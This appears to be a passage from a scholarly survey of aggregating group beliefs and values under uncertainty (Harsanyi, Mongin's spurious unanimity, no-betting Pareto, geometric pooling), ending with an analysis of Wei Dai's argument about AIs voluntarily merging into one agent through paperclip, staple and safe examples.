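Danan and colleagues prove a second theorem with a weaker Pareto condition, which applies only when all members value the options' possible outcomes in the same way. The group's utility function is again a weighted sum, but its set of probabilities may now contain any average of probabilities that its members consider plausible. The Commission could use anything from 10% to 60%, even if the two governments' ranges didn't overlap. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) reaches a similar result for a group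 that uses the worst-case rule. That group's utilities and probabilities must both be weighted averages of its members'. Both results allow the group to ignore some unanimous preferences, which needs its own defence.

### Leaving expected utility is not enough

Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, argue that strong Pareto conflicts separately with two of Savage's axioms, P3 and P4. On their account, a group that stops maximising expected utility but keeps either axiom still cannot always have a complete ranking that respects unanimity.

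Under P4, the state an agent would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. Suppose Ann gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1. If the prize benefits only Ann, she would rather bet on state 1 and Ben doesn't care, so under strong Pareto the group must bet on state 1. If the prize benefits only Ben, the group must bet on state 2. The group's bet therefore depends on the prize, which violates P4 however the group calculates the value of its options.

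P3 is the state-independence condition. Let outcome A be worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, let B be worth the reverse, and let C be worth 0.6 to each. Suppose Ann gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives state 2 a probability of 0.9. An option that gives A in state 1 and B in state 2 is then worth 0.9 to each, so both prefer it to C. But if the group prefers C to both A and B, it considers C better in every state. The worst-case rule and the mixed rule both rank an option higher when it is better in every state, so a group that applies either rule to its own utilities chooses C.

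When members themselves use such rules, the conflict arises even if they have the same beliefs. Suppose Ann and Ben both think the probability of state 1 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and both use the worst-case rule. The option that gives A in state 1 and B in state 2 is worth 0.3 to each of them, so both prefer outcome D, which is worth 0.4 to each for certain. But if the group adds up their utilities, it values A and B at 1 each and D at 0.8, so it ranks the option above D. The members disagree with the group because Ann is guarding against state 2 and Ben against state 1, though only one of those states can occur.

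Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud studied this problem in *On the impossibility of preference aggregation under uncertainty* (2005) and in a 2008 article. According to Zuber's *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (2015), the later result covers a family of preferences that depart from expected utility. Such preferences cannot in general be combined consistently, even if the members share the same beliefs, unless the members and the group are all neutral towards uncertainty.

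Zuber then proves a broader result. He assumes that the members and the group all have complete, transitive and continuous preferences, favour an option that is better in every state, and obey independence when probabilities are known. He also assumes the same kind of diversity in the members' values as in the Commission example. The group can then satisfy strong Pareto only if everyone maximises expected utility with the same probabilities, as in Harsanyi's group. Going beyond expected utility therefore makes the problem worse, because agreeing about the facts is no longer enough.

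The examples with C and D don't apply to a group that has only the preferences all its members share, because it doesn't rank C or D against A or B. The group still violates P4, but Savage used that axiom to get a single ranking of how likely events are, which this group doesn't claim to have.

### Indecision and certain losses

A group without a single probability function can be left undecided. In 2014 Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed that a social planner prefer one policy to another only if it is better under every average of individuals' beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) objects that this leaves some policies unranked. The problem grows with the population, because each new person can widen the set of averages but never narrow it. The planner may therefore lose preferences but can't gain any. A large society is likely to include somebody who takes an extreme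 view of almost any policy.

Danan and colleagues think a wide set gives policymakers more flexibility. They prove that any option with the highest expected utility under some function in the interior of the set is acceptable, meaning that no available alternative is definitely better. If the town's set contains every probability of high demand from 0.3 to 0.8, the permanent library is best above 0.5 and the mobile one below it, so both are acceptable, while doing nothing is never best. They also prove that any transitive way of completing the ranking that meets a mild continuity condition amounts to a mixture of best and worst cases, so a society that has to choose is in effect deciding how cautious to be. The weight on the worst case can vary from option to option, which even allows the society to pick one probability function from the set and maximise expected utility.

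Incomplete preferences can also lead a group through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the town has a contract for the permanent library. It may swap this for the mobile library, since it has no preference between them. Because Ann and Ben still disagree, it may then swap the mobile library for a permanent one that is 0.5 worse than the original. A defender can reply that the rule only permitted these swaps, whereas the Acme board's rule required it to buy both losing bets. If the town compares whole sequences of trades in advance, both residents prefer keeping the original contract to making both swaps, and so does the town.

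New evidence can make the problem worse by widening the group's set of probabilities. Suppose that Ann now gives high demand a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1. A surveyor who knows the answer privately tosses a fair coin and reports only whether the two match, where heads matches high demand and tails matches low. Before the report, Ann and Ben both give heads a probability of 0.5. If the surveyor reports a match, Ann raises this to 0.9 and Ben lowers it to 0.1. If she reports a mismatch, they do the reverse. Either report therefore widens the group's range for heads from exactly 0.5 to the interval between 0.1 and 0.9. Statisticians call this dilation, and Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman examined it in 1993.

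A group that follows the worst-case rule can lose money this way. Before the report, it pays 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads, because both members value the ticket at 50 cents. After either report, the ticket's worst-case value is 10 cents, so the group sells it for 20 and is certain to lose 20 cents overall. With the mixed rule, the group sells only if it gives the worst case more than 87.5% of the weight. Under the unanimity rule, it may sell but doesn't have to. A Bayesian group that started with the equally weighted average of Ann's and Ben's opinions would put the probability of heads at 0.5 before and after the report, so it would keep the ticket.

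Defenders can accept the wider range as accurate, because the report gives Ann and Ben opposite reasons about the coin when they disagree about demand. The sale is harder to defend. A worst-case group could decide beforehand to buy the ticket and keep it, a plan both members value at 10 cents, but it would then have to stick to the plan when its own rule favoured selling. Or it could foresee the sale and refuse to buy, which is safe but means turning down a bet both members want. Seidenfeld had argued in 1988 that this kind of trouble over time comes from giving up independence, and that an agent can give up completeness without that trouble. His argument favours the unanimity rule over the worst-case rule, although the unanimity rule leaves the town without an answer about its library.

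## Which unanimous preferences should count, from 1997

A group agent can keep both a single probability function and a complete ranking if it ignores some of the preferences that all its members share. This approach needs a rule for which shared preferences the agent may ignore. In 1997 Mongin proposed discounting agreement that rests on opposed beliefs and opposed values, which he called spurious unanimity. Other economists spent years building on his argument before a journal published it as *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015).

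### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In Mongin's example, a bridge could link a small, poor country with traditional crafts and farming to a fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for it as soon as the poor country's inhabitants agree. Some of them expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign products and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they look forward to that. The others treasure the old way of life and think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin denies that this gives the organisation any reason to fund it.

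He starts from the idea that a representative should have reasons for preferring one option to another. In his view, the mere fact that people prefer something is not such a reason, because people can prefer what is bad for them, as smokers do. The representative also shouldn't bring in values of its own, so it has to draw its reasons from its members' reasons. When those conflict, it needs a way to decide between them, and the members' agreement on the conclusion doesn't provide one. The representative can still support the bridge, but only by siding with one group's reasons against the other's.

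Such cases are common in Savage's theory. Suppose Ann gives an event a probability of 0.6 and Ben gives it 0.5. Ann prefers outcome A to outcome B, and Ben prefers B to A. Because Savage's events can be divided as finely as we like, some part of this event is nine-tenths as likely as the whole according to both of them. Ann therefore gives that part a probability of 0.54, and Ben gives it 0.45. Both prefer "A if it happens, B if it doesn't" to the reverse, because each thinks this makes their preferred outcome more likely. Whenever two people disagree about a probability and rank two outcomes in opposite ways, they will have shared preferences of this kind.

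Mongin also applies his argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want only the first effect and the sentimentalists only the second, but each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin would discount this agreement too. This is harder to accept, because each group will get what it expected and will still think the bargain worthwhile. In the original example, one group will discover that the bridge has done the opposite of what it wanted. The likelihood of such a mistake seems a better reason to discount an agreement than a difference in motives.

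### The right to act on one's own beliefs

The best case against Mongin is that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs, even mistaken ones. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) presents and then criticises the usual economic version of this argument, which is that if Ann and Bob choose to trade, each must prefer trading to not trading, so nobody else has a reason to interfere. The bridge's supporters could add that they would build it themselves if they had the money. A representative that refuses to do what all its members would do without it seems to act more like their guardian.

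Mongin partly answers this by distinguishing unanimous preferences from unanimous decisions. Voters may all choose the same president for strategic reasons, even if some rank her last. Democratic principles make her election legitimate, though the voters' preferences were not unanimous. By the same reasoning, a unanimous vote for the bridge could oblige a government to build it without showing that the bridge is good for anyone. Mongin's argument is therefore stronger against a representative meant to judge what would be best for its members than against one meant to carry out their instructions.

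Consent also carries less weight when it depends on a mistake that the representative can detect. Each duellist accepts the risk of dying because he thinks it is small, though his opponent thinks it is large. A representative that knows both estimates can tell that at least one of them is wrong, even if it can't tell which.

Another reply is that choices do not determine probabilities if utilities can vary with the state, so there may be no beliefs for the members to disagree about. Pivato and Tchouante, in a 2022 draft, report that this was one reason Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont rejected attempts to weaken the ex ante Pareto condition. Sprumont keeps the condition at full strength and combines the members' rankings of uncertain options directly, but his groups no longer maximise expected utility. Dietrich observes that someone who thinks beliefs are only a way of describing choices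 can dismiss the idea of spurious unanimity. Those who think beliefs are real worry instead that some spurious agreements may go unnoticed.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) defends the distinction between beliefs and values by pointing to how people treat them. Someone thinking of retiring to Greenland in twenty years might ask an expert how warm it will be, and would value the answer because it is not just a matter of taste. People also criticise each other's odds as unreasonable, which they seldom do with a preference for apples. This defence is good when the representative can ask its members what they expect, rather than having to infer it from their choices.

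### Agreement on the relevant probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) based a theorem on Mongin's diagnosis in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. They apply the Pareto condition only to options for which every member assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. The members may value the outcomes differently and may disagree about any event that doesn't affect these options.

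The theorem assumes that the members and the group all maximise expected utility in Savage's sense. The group satisfies the restricted condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probability function is a weighted sum of their probability functions, where the weights in the second sum add up to 1.

The part about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, because options with agreed probabilities are like his lotteries. The part about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition applies only when the members have no relevant disagreement. Suppose Ann and Ben both give an event a probability of 1/2. They are then indifferent between getting a prize if it happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2.

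Now suppose Ann gives a probability of 0.6 both to a wet May and to a wet June, and Ben gives 0.3 to each, but the group gives 0.5 to a wet May and 0.4 to a wet June. Because events are finely divisible, there is an event to which Ann, Ben and the group each give the average of their own probabilities for a wet June and a dry May. For Ann this is the average of 0.6 and 0.4, and for Ben the average of 0.3 and 0.7, so both give the event 0.5. The group gives it the average of 0.4 and 0.5, or 0.45. But the group has to give 0.5 to any event that both members give 0.5, so its probabilities for May and June break the rule. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on its members' probabilities for that event. It must also preserve averages, and only a weighted sum does so.

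The theorem doesn't require the weights to be positive. If Ann gives an event a probability of 0.6 and Ben gives it 0.4, weights of 2 and −1 would make the group's probability 0.8, which is higher than either of theirs. Stronger conditions on strict preferences rule out negative weights, and further conditions ensure that every member has some influence.

In this paper's original version of the duel, each man values losing, which is fatal, at −5, winning at 1 and no duel at 0. Each would fight only if he thought his chance of winning was better than five in six, and both think so. The restricted condition does not apply, because they disagree about who would win. A group that weights them equally values the duel at −2, whatever it believes about who would win. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not justify the duel by pointing to the men's agreement. They don't claim to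 have shown that it should be stopped. They also see a political use for their theorem, because a ruling party might feel excused from representing the minority if nobody could combine the preferences of a whole society.

### Would any shared belief justify the deal?

People who trade rarely agree exactly on the probabilities, so the restricted condition applies to few real exchanges. In 2014, Gilboa and colleagues proposed a more permissive test. An exchange counts as an improvement if everyone involved prefers it by their own beliefs, and if there is a single probability function, which nobody has to believe, under which they would all prefer it.

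In one of their examples, Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry gives it only a 30% chance. He will invest $1 million for half of the profit, which would give him $4.5 million if the company succeeds. He expects to gain $650,000, and the deal would be worthwhile for him at any chance of success above about 18%. Agnes has nothing to lose, so she gains at any chance above zero. The deal passes because they would both want it if they shared an estimate such as 50%.

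Ann and Bill, by contrast, are betting on the price of oil. Each has a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. Ann gets both dollars if it does, and Bill gets both if it doesn't, so each expects to have $1.33. The bet fails because no shared probability would make it attractive to both. The probability would have to be above 1/2 for Ann and below 1/2 for Bill. Mathematically, the bet is the same as a trade in which someone who prefers apples swaps a banana for an apple with someone who prefers bananas. Gayer and colleagues add that the fruit trade is a clear case only if the preferences are basic tastes. If one trader prefers apples because he thinks they are healthier, his preference depends on a belief that others could dispute.

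The original duel fails the no-betting test because the two men can't both have a better than five in six chance of winning. But the version with a cautious man and a reckless man passes, because if both gave the cautious man a 0.9 chance of winning, the duel would be worth 0.4 to him and 0.1 to the reckless man, who doesn't mind losing. It passes even though the reckless man actually thinks his opponent will probably die.

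Gayer and colleagues also consider a stricter test, under which each person's beliefs must imply that everyone involved will gain. The duel fails this test because, by the reckless man's probabilities, it is worth −4.1 to the cautious man. The test also blocks some ordinary business. An inventor named Ada wants to work sixteen hours a day for three years on a company that she thinks has a 90% chance of success. Her investor, Babbage, thinks it has only a 30% chance. That is enough for him to invest, but he would tell his own daughter not to take on that work. The stricter test suits a representative who must not exploit one member for another's benefit, but it can count Babbage's pessimism against Ada's own plan for her life.

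Neither test gives a group agent a full set of preferences, and the no-betting test can approve two steps while rejecting their combined result. Suppose Ann gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, Ben gives it 0.1, and both care only about their expected amount of money:

| Change | Ann in state 1 | Ann in state 2 | Ben in state 1 | Ben in state 2 | Shared probabilities of state 1 under which both gain |
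|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | +3 | −1 | −100 | +100 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Second step | +200 | −300 | −1 | +3 | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Both steps | +203 | −301 | −101 | +103 | None |

Ann and Ben want both steps, and each step passes the test. The two steps combined fail it, because Ann would need a probability above about 0.60 and Ben would need one below about 0.50. A group that ranked its options by this test would have preferences that are not transitive.

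Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the test might also be too narrow for people who are not Bayesian. Suppose Ann has a ticket that pays a dollar in state 1 and Ben has one that pays a dollar in state 2. Both think the probability of state 1 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and both use the worst-case rule, so each values their own ticket at 30 cents. If they agree to split the dollar, each gets 50 cents for certain. Yet no single probability makes both gain, because Ann gains only if state 1 is less likely than state 2, and Ben gains only if it is more likely. The test therefore classes the deal as a bet, even though it removes all the risk.

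Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong's criterion evaluates an exchange under every average of the members' beliefs. It can show that an exchange is bad, whereas the no-betting test can only fail to show that it is acceptable. If a planner adds up utilities with equal weights, the original duel is bad under every belief. The oil bet only transfers money, so a planner who cares only about the total is indifferent to it, but would oppose it if a broker charged a fee. The criterion gives no answer in the version with the reckless man, because the duel is good for the group if the cautious man's chance of winning is above 0.8 and bad if it is below, and the averages of the two men's beliefs run from 0.15 to 0.85. The criterion also requires the planner to choose how to compare people's utilities, which the no-betting test does not.

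### When each member knows half

A group can go wrong by following its members even when they agree on the relevant probabilities. Mongin showed this in 1997 with an example about an urn. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Ann and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back, and someone asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Ann drew a white ball, so the number is even only if Ben did too, and she answers 0.1. Ben also drew a white ball and gives the same answer. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that the number is certainly even, because a person who had drawn a black ball would have said 0.9, so both balls must have been white.

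Mongin considered requiring the group to follow its members only when they agreed on both the probability ranking and the utility ranking behind their preference, but he used the urn to reject this idea. A Bayesian group that obeys the requirement must adopt any probability ranking its members share, so it would think the number of white balls was probably odd.

In 2020 Mongin and Marcus Pivato called this problem complementary ignorance and raised it against the restricted Pareto condition. Suppose Ann and Ben can bet that the number is odd or that it is even, for the same prize. Both prefer to bet on odd, and they agree exactly about the probabilities. The restricted condition, stated for strict preferences, therefore requires the group to bet on odd, which is certain to lose.

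The group could avoid the mistake by looking at its members' other opinions. Ann has ruled out every state in which she drew a black ball, and Ben has ruled out every state in which he drew one. Pivato and Tchouante stress that a planner who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition already has this information. Averaging Ann's and Ben's beliefs loses it, because each still gives some probability to states that the other has ruled out. A geometric pool with some weight on each member gives probability 1 to the only state that neither has ruled out, in which both balls are white.

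### A group that also updates

Dietrich also objects to the restricted condition because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Suppose everyone is confident that Brexit would harm the British economy. Some believe that the government's advisers said so and are reliable, while others believe that the advisers denied it and are usually wrong. Everyone therefore favours staying in the European Union and agrees on the probability behind that preference, but their agreement depends on conflicting beliefs about the advisers. Dietrich calls this an indirectly spurious unanimity. He proposes applying the Pareto condition only when the members give the same probability to every event.

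This leaves a very weak condition, but Dietrich also requires the group to update by conditionalisation when all its members learn the same thing, and its preferences not to change abruptly when the members' preferences change slightly. He assumes that there is always at least one state that no member rules out. His main theorem holds the members' values fixed but lets their beliefs change. The group then satisfies the conditions exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probability function is a weighted geometric average of their probability functions.

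To see why the result about values holds, suppose everyone learns which state is true. The members now have the same beliefs, so the Pareto condition applies, and by Harsanyi's theorem the group's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Conditionalisation changes only probabilities, so the group must have had that utility function before it learnt anything. The geometric average then follows from the need to conditionalise, much as it did for pools of opinion alone.

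Dietrich's duel shows the difference from ordinary averaging. The group weights the two men equally and values the duel at 0.5 if the cautious man wins and −2 if the reckless man wins. Then both men learn that the reckless man does not have a better weapon:

| How the group forms its beliefs | Chance that the cautious man would win, before | Value of the duel, before | Chance that the cautious man would win, after | Value of the duel, after |
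|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the men's beliefs each time | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Averages once, then conditionalises | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Uses the geometric pool each time | 0.50 | −0.74 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The group in the first row can't keep to a plan. Before the news, it values "fight only if we learn that he has no better weapon" at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.05, so it prefers this plan to calling off the duel. When the news arrives, it averages the men's new beliefs and calls off the duel. The geometric group also prefers the plan, though by less than 0.01, and carries it out.

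Dietrich's theorem covers groups whose preferences depend only on their members' current preferences. The group in the second row does not violate it, because that group's preferences also depend on what its members used to think, as they do in a linear pool with Raiffa's changing weights.

The theorem also excludes cases with exactly two states. If the only states were a win for the cautious man and a win for the reckless man, any news that ruled out one would make everyone certain of the other. Averaging would then never conflict with conditionalisation, and averaged beliefs would satisfy all of Dietrich's conditions.

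When the members' values can change as well, Dietrich proves that the weights may depend on those values but not on anyone's beliefs. The 2004 theorem doesn't rule out weights that depend on beliefs because, like Harsanyi's, it applies to one set of preferences at a time.

Under geometric pooling, the group's probabilities depend on how finely it divides the states. Dietrich replies that arithmetic averaging is not much safer in practice, since people who become aware of new possibilities also revise their old probabilities. A more serious problem is that Dietrich's groups can violate the restricted Pareto condition, as Acme's board would if it used a geometric pool and turned down the first bet. Dietrich conjectures that the two approaches can't be combined unless one member determines all the group's beliefs. A group that used both would have to average beliefs arithmetically and geometrically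 at once, and the two averages generally agree only when one member has all the weight.

### Values first, beliefs later

Pivato and Tchouante think these theorems address too much at once. How to weigh people's interests is an ethical question, and how to combine their evidence is a question about knowledge, so they want separate conditions for the two questions. For the ethical question, they need options that people with different beliefs will evaluate using nearly the same probabilities.

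They find these in what the economist Mark Machina called almost-objective uncertainty. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had used the idea to explain why people can agree about a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works. Suppose an instrument will show a number between 0 and 1. Ann thinks high numbers are more likely, with a probability density that rises in a straight line from zero, and Ben's density falls in the same way. They disagree about the number but hardly at all about its later digits:

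| Event | Ann's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The number is below 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The first decimal digit is even | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The second decimal digit is even | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| The third decimal digit is even | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

Their Pareto condition applies only to options that depend on events like these, and only to preferences that persist as we move to later digits. If all the members have such a preference, the group must not have the opposite one. Pivato and Tchouante prove that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with no negative weights. They assume that everyone ranks at least one pair of lotteries over outcomes in the same order. The condition doesn't limit the group's beliefs. The theorem also covers members who use the worst-case rule or a mixture of best and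 worst cases.

Private evidence causes much less trouble here. If Ann learns that the number is above 0.5, her probability that the second digit is even moves only from 0.495 to 0.497, and the change is even smaller for later digits. The restricted condition applies to every event on which the members agree, including when they agree because each knows something different. Pivato and Tchouante need only some events on which agreement is dependable.

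They also offer a condition for beliefs. It applies when two options lead to the same two possible outcomes and the members and the group all rank those outcomes in the same order. If all the members prefer one of the options, the group must prefer it too. For Bayesian members and a Bayesian group, this makes the group's probability function an average of its members'. But the bet on the urn has this form, so the condition leads the group to bet on an odd number of white balls. Someone worried about complementary ignorance can accept only the condition for values and combine the members' evidence in another way.

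None of these proposals refutes Mongin's impossibility theorem. Outside special cases, a Bayesian group whose members differ in both beliefs and values must still take its beliefs or its values from one member, or refuse some things all of them want. For example, a group that adopts Pivato and Tchouante's condition for values, and weights the cautious man and the reckless man equally, will want the duel only if it believes the cautious man has more than a 0.8 chance of winning, even though both men want to fight whatever the group believes. Mongin and his successors give reasons to think some of these refusals are justified, but they don't agree on which ones.

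## The argument about merging AIs, 2008

Someone invited to join a merger can refuse, whereas citizens usually have to accept it when their government overrules a wish they all share. In July 2008, Dai compared AIs to companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to monitor managers whose interests differ from theirs.

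AIs could merge without permanent monitoring. They would only need to check, while building the new AI, that it would pursue the agreed utility function. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what program an existing AI runs, and therefore suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge until only one was left. Minds that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to share one combined utility function, with a trusted third party to enforce the deal. But this process might stop when two blocs remained, because they would have no third party.

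The new AI would average its predecessors' beliefs and values, so it would resemble the ex post group that called off the duel. In Dai's two examples from September, the AIs would refuse to build it.

### Paperclips and staples

In Dai's first example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but they have a reason to cooperate because they could both fail, either by fighting a destructive war or by each converting half the universe.

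Dai gives no odds, so suppose that a merged AI would have a 0.6 chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 0.5 chance if it pursued staples. If the two AIs fought instead, each would have a 0.2 chance. Their prospects are then as follows:

| Arrangement | Paperclip AI's chance of success | Staple AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Merged AI with equal weights | 0.60 | 0 |
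| Fair coin decides the goal | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Coin that picks staples 6 times in 11 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With equal weights on the two goals, the merged AI devotes everything to paperclips, even if they are only slightly easier to make than staples. The staple AI would do better in a war, so it refuses to merge.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If paperclips get a weight of 5/11 and staples get 6/11, pursuing either goal has an expected utility of 3/11, and so does every lottery between them. The merged AI could toss a coin, but it would be indifferent between doing that and just making paperclips, so the staple AI can't rely on it to toss the coin. If the chance of success with staples rose from 0.5 to 0.51, the merged AI would pursue staples alone.

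Dai concluded that the two AIs need a successor that values a lottery between the goals more than either goal for certain, which standard decision theory does not allow. Diamond's government had the same preference when it tossed a coin for an indivisible good, and no choice of weights can produce that preference. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* also derives a conflict with the independence axiom from weak assumptions about fairness, using only lotteries decided by a fair coin. But the paperclip and staple AIs don't care about fairness. Each wants the best chance for itself, and a lottery is the only kind of plan that both will accept.

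This depends on the AIs having all-or-nothing goals. If each AI's utility were the square root of its share of the universe, a merged AI that weighted the two utilities equally would give half the universe to each goal, and both original AIs would get a utility of about 0.71.

Dai also assumes that the AIs know the odds before they merge. Suppose instead that one goal will have a 0.6 chance of success and the other a 0.5 chance, and that each is equally likely to be the easier one. A merged AI that weights the goals equally will find out which is easier and pursue it. Each predecessor then has a 0.3 chance of seeing its goal achieved, compared with 0.275 if a fair coin decides which goal to pursue. Because their uncertainty already gives each the same chance of having its goal chosen as the coin would, both would be willing to create an ordinary Bayesian AI.

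### Tossing the coin first

Even when the odds are known, the AIs can toss a coin to decide whose goal the new AI will have. A later reply on LessWrong, an online forum where Dai's argument resurfaced, proposed that they hand over their power, toss a coin that both trust, and then build an AI that maximises the winner's utility function. A fair coin gives both of them a better chance than war does, and the AI they build is a Bayesian agent with one goal.

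Before the toss, the pair still violates independence, because together they prefer the lottery to either goal. But their successor doesn't inherit this preference. Dai's paperclip example therefore shows that a fixed weighted sum can be unacceptable to AIs that could still agree to create some Bayesian agent.

The chances don't have to be equal, although Dai says that each AI should insist on a probability of success close to 50%. What an AI will accept depends on what it expects if the deal fails, so a stronger AI could demand better odds. If war gave the staple AI a 0.05 chance of success, it would gain from any coin toss that picked staples with a probability above 0.1.

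Another proposal on the forum keeps the weighted sum but has the AIs draw the weights at random from a distribution they have bargained over. If every weight for paperclips from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the merged AI will pursue paperclips whenever the weight is above 5/11. The paperclip AI then has about a 0.33 chance of success, and the staple AI has about a 0.23 chance. Unlike a coin toss between two single-minded AIs, this method can also select a good compromise. In the town where Ann wants a library and Ben wants a pool, any weight for Ann between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to the hall, which suits both fairly well.

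Both methods require the AIs to give up their assets before they know the result. Once the coin has landed, the loser has no chance under the deal and a 0.2 chance in a war, so it would rather fight. A 2017 post on LessWrong, *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, led to a discussion of whether such a handover could work. One participant suggested that the AIs build their successor in a place both can monitor, transfer their resources gradually and then shut down. Another objected that one AI could still cheat when both were supposed to shut down. The first participant thought an AI could devise a secure method even if people couldn't, but nobody described one.

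### The safe

Dai's other example is about beliefs. Two AIs find an alien object that looks like a safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they may try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils (units of utility) and the best other use of a dollar at 2 utils. The AIs started with different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence, so each is 90% confident in a different combination.

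If the AIs stay separate, each pays for its guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils, which is more than the 2 it could get from the dollar elsewhere. If they merge and average their priors, the merged AI gives each guess a probability of about 0.45. A guess is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils, so it tries neither. Even if each AI had given its remaining 10% to the other's guess, a guess would be worth only 1.5. The AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

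Dai presents this as a difference in the AIs' priors, "as opposed to their utility functions", but the refusal also depends on their separate interests. As in the duel, their interests conflict as well as their beliefs, because each AI in the calculation keeps what its own guess wins. If they shared the prize and the money, each would want to buy only its own guess and save the other dollar, since buying both would mean spending dollars worth 4 utils to win at most 3. They would then resemble Acme's directors, and an AI with averaged beliefs would respect everything they agreed on.

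Tossing a coin before the merger is less useful here. Suppose the winner's successor gets both dollars, spends one on the winner's guess and uses the other for something worth 2 utils. The winner expects 2.7 + 2 = 4.7 utils and the loser gets nothing, so before the toss each AI expects 2.35. That is less than the 2.7 it expects on its own, so both will still refuse unless the merger saves each of them more than 0.35 utils in other ways.

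The AIs could instead order their successor to try both guesses whatever it believes. This would work for one safe, but AIs with different priors will disagree about many things they have not yet thought of, so they can't write an order for each disagreement. They would need a general rule under which their successor judges each AI's gains by that AI's own beliefs. The mathematician Andrew Critch later proved that a machine serving two principals must follow such a rule, or some other policy would be better for both.

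### Should anyone want both guesses?

Trying both guesses fails the no-betting test, which a deal passes only if a single set of probabilities could make it attractive to everyone. Each AI gains only if its guess has a probability above 2/3. Only one combination opens the lock, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and they can't both be above 2/3. The AIs are in effect betting against each other, and together they lose at least 1 util whichever combination is right.

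The loss grows with more AIs. If ten AIs each had 90% confidence in a different combination, they would together spend dollars worth 20 utils on a prize worth 3. *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off* notes that arguments from guaranteed losses appeal to a fear of exploitation by malicious outsiders, and that they are usually meant to apply to a single person. Ten AIs with separate funds are not a single person, but an AI that had replaced them all would pay for every losing guess itself.

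An AI that is free to refuse the merger has no reason to care about this total. It judges the merger by its own beliefs, which imply that it would lose 0.7 utils if the successor ignored the safe. So if AIs really have different priors and can each veto the merger, it is plausible that, as Dai predicts, they won't voluntarily become a Bayesian agent with averaged priors.

Someone designing an AI for a society can reach the opposite conclusion about the same safe. If two citizens each want public money spent on their own guess, their AI can keep the money on the grounds that at least one of them is mistaken. This overrules a plan that both prefer, but they prefer it only because they disagree about the combination. The safe example therefore supports Dai's conclusion for voluntary mergers, but it supports the conclusion for a society only if citizens have a right to have their bets honoured.

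The paperclip example is more relevant to a society. Citizens may have incompatible goals even if they agree on all the probabilities, and an AI that always served the slightly easier goal would leave some citizens with nothing. Those citizens could complain that this was unfair even if they had no veto.

Bargaining is also a doubtful guide to how much weight each citizen should get. In the 2017 discussion, someone objected that utility functions could not be combined, and the reply was to use a weighted sum "with weights determined by bargaining". But the same discussion included an example in which one AI had a button that could destroy half of what the other valued, and the conclusion was that a merged AI would give more weight to the goals of the AI with the button. Two AIs that want to avoid a war may have to accept such terms, but a society has no reason to design an AI that favours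 whichever citizens could do the most damage.

### Probability as caring

Some contributors to LessWrong would deny that the two AIs at the safe disagree about a fact. Dai had described one way to argue this by the end of 2009, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which considers four accounts of what a probability measures. In one account, every possible world is real, and an agent's probability for a world is how much the agent cares about what happens there. Dai leaned towards this account because any prior seems arbitrary before there is evidence, and people already accept some arbitrariness in what someone cares about.

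One participant in the 2017 discussion used this idea to give merging AIs the same prior. An agent that is 90% confident of heads makes the same choices as one that puts heads at 50% but cares nine times as much about what happens if the coin lands heads. If each AI at the safe originally gave its own guess a 90% chance of being right and the other's guess the remaining 10%, we can redescribe them as agreeing that each guess has a 50% chance. Each AI's utilities are then multiplied by 1.8 in the world where its own guess is right and by 0.2 in the world where the other's is right.

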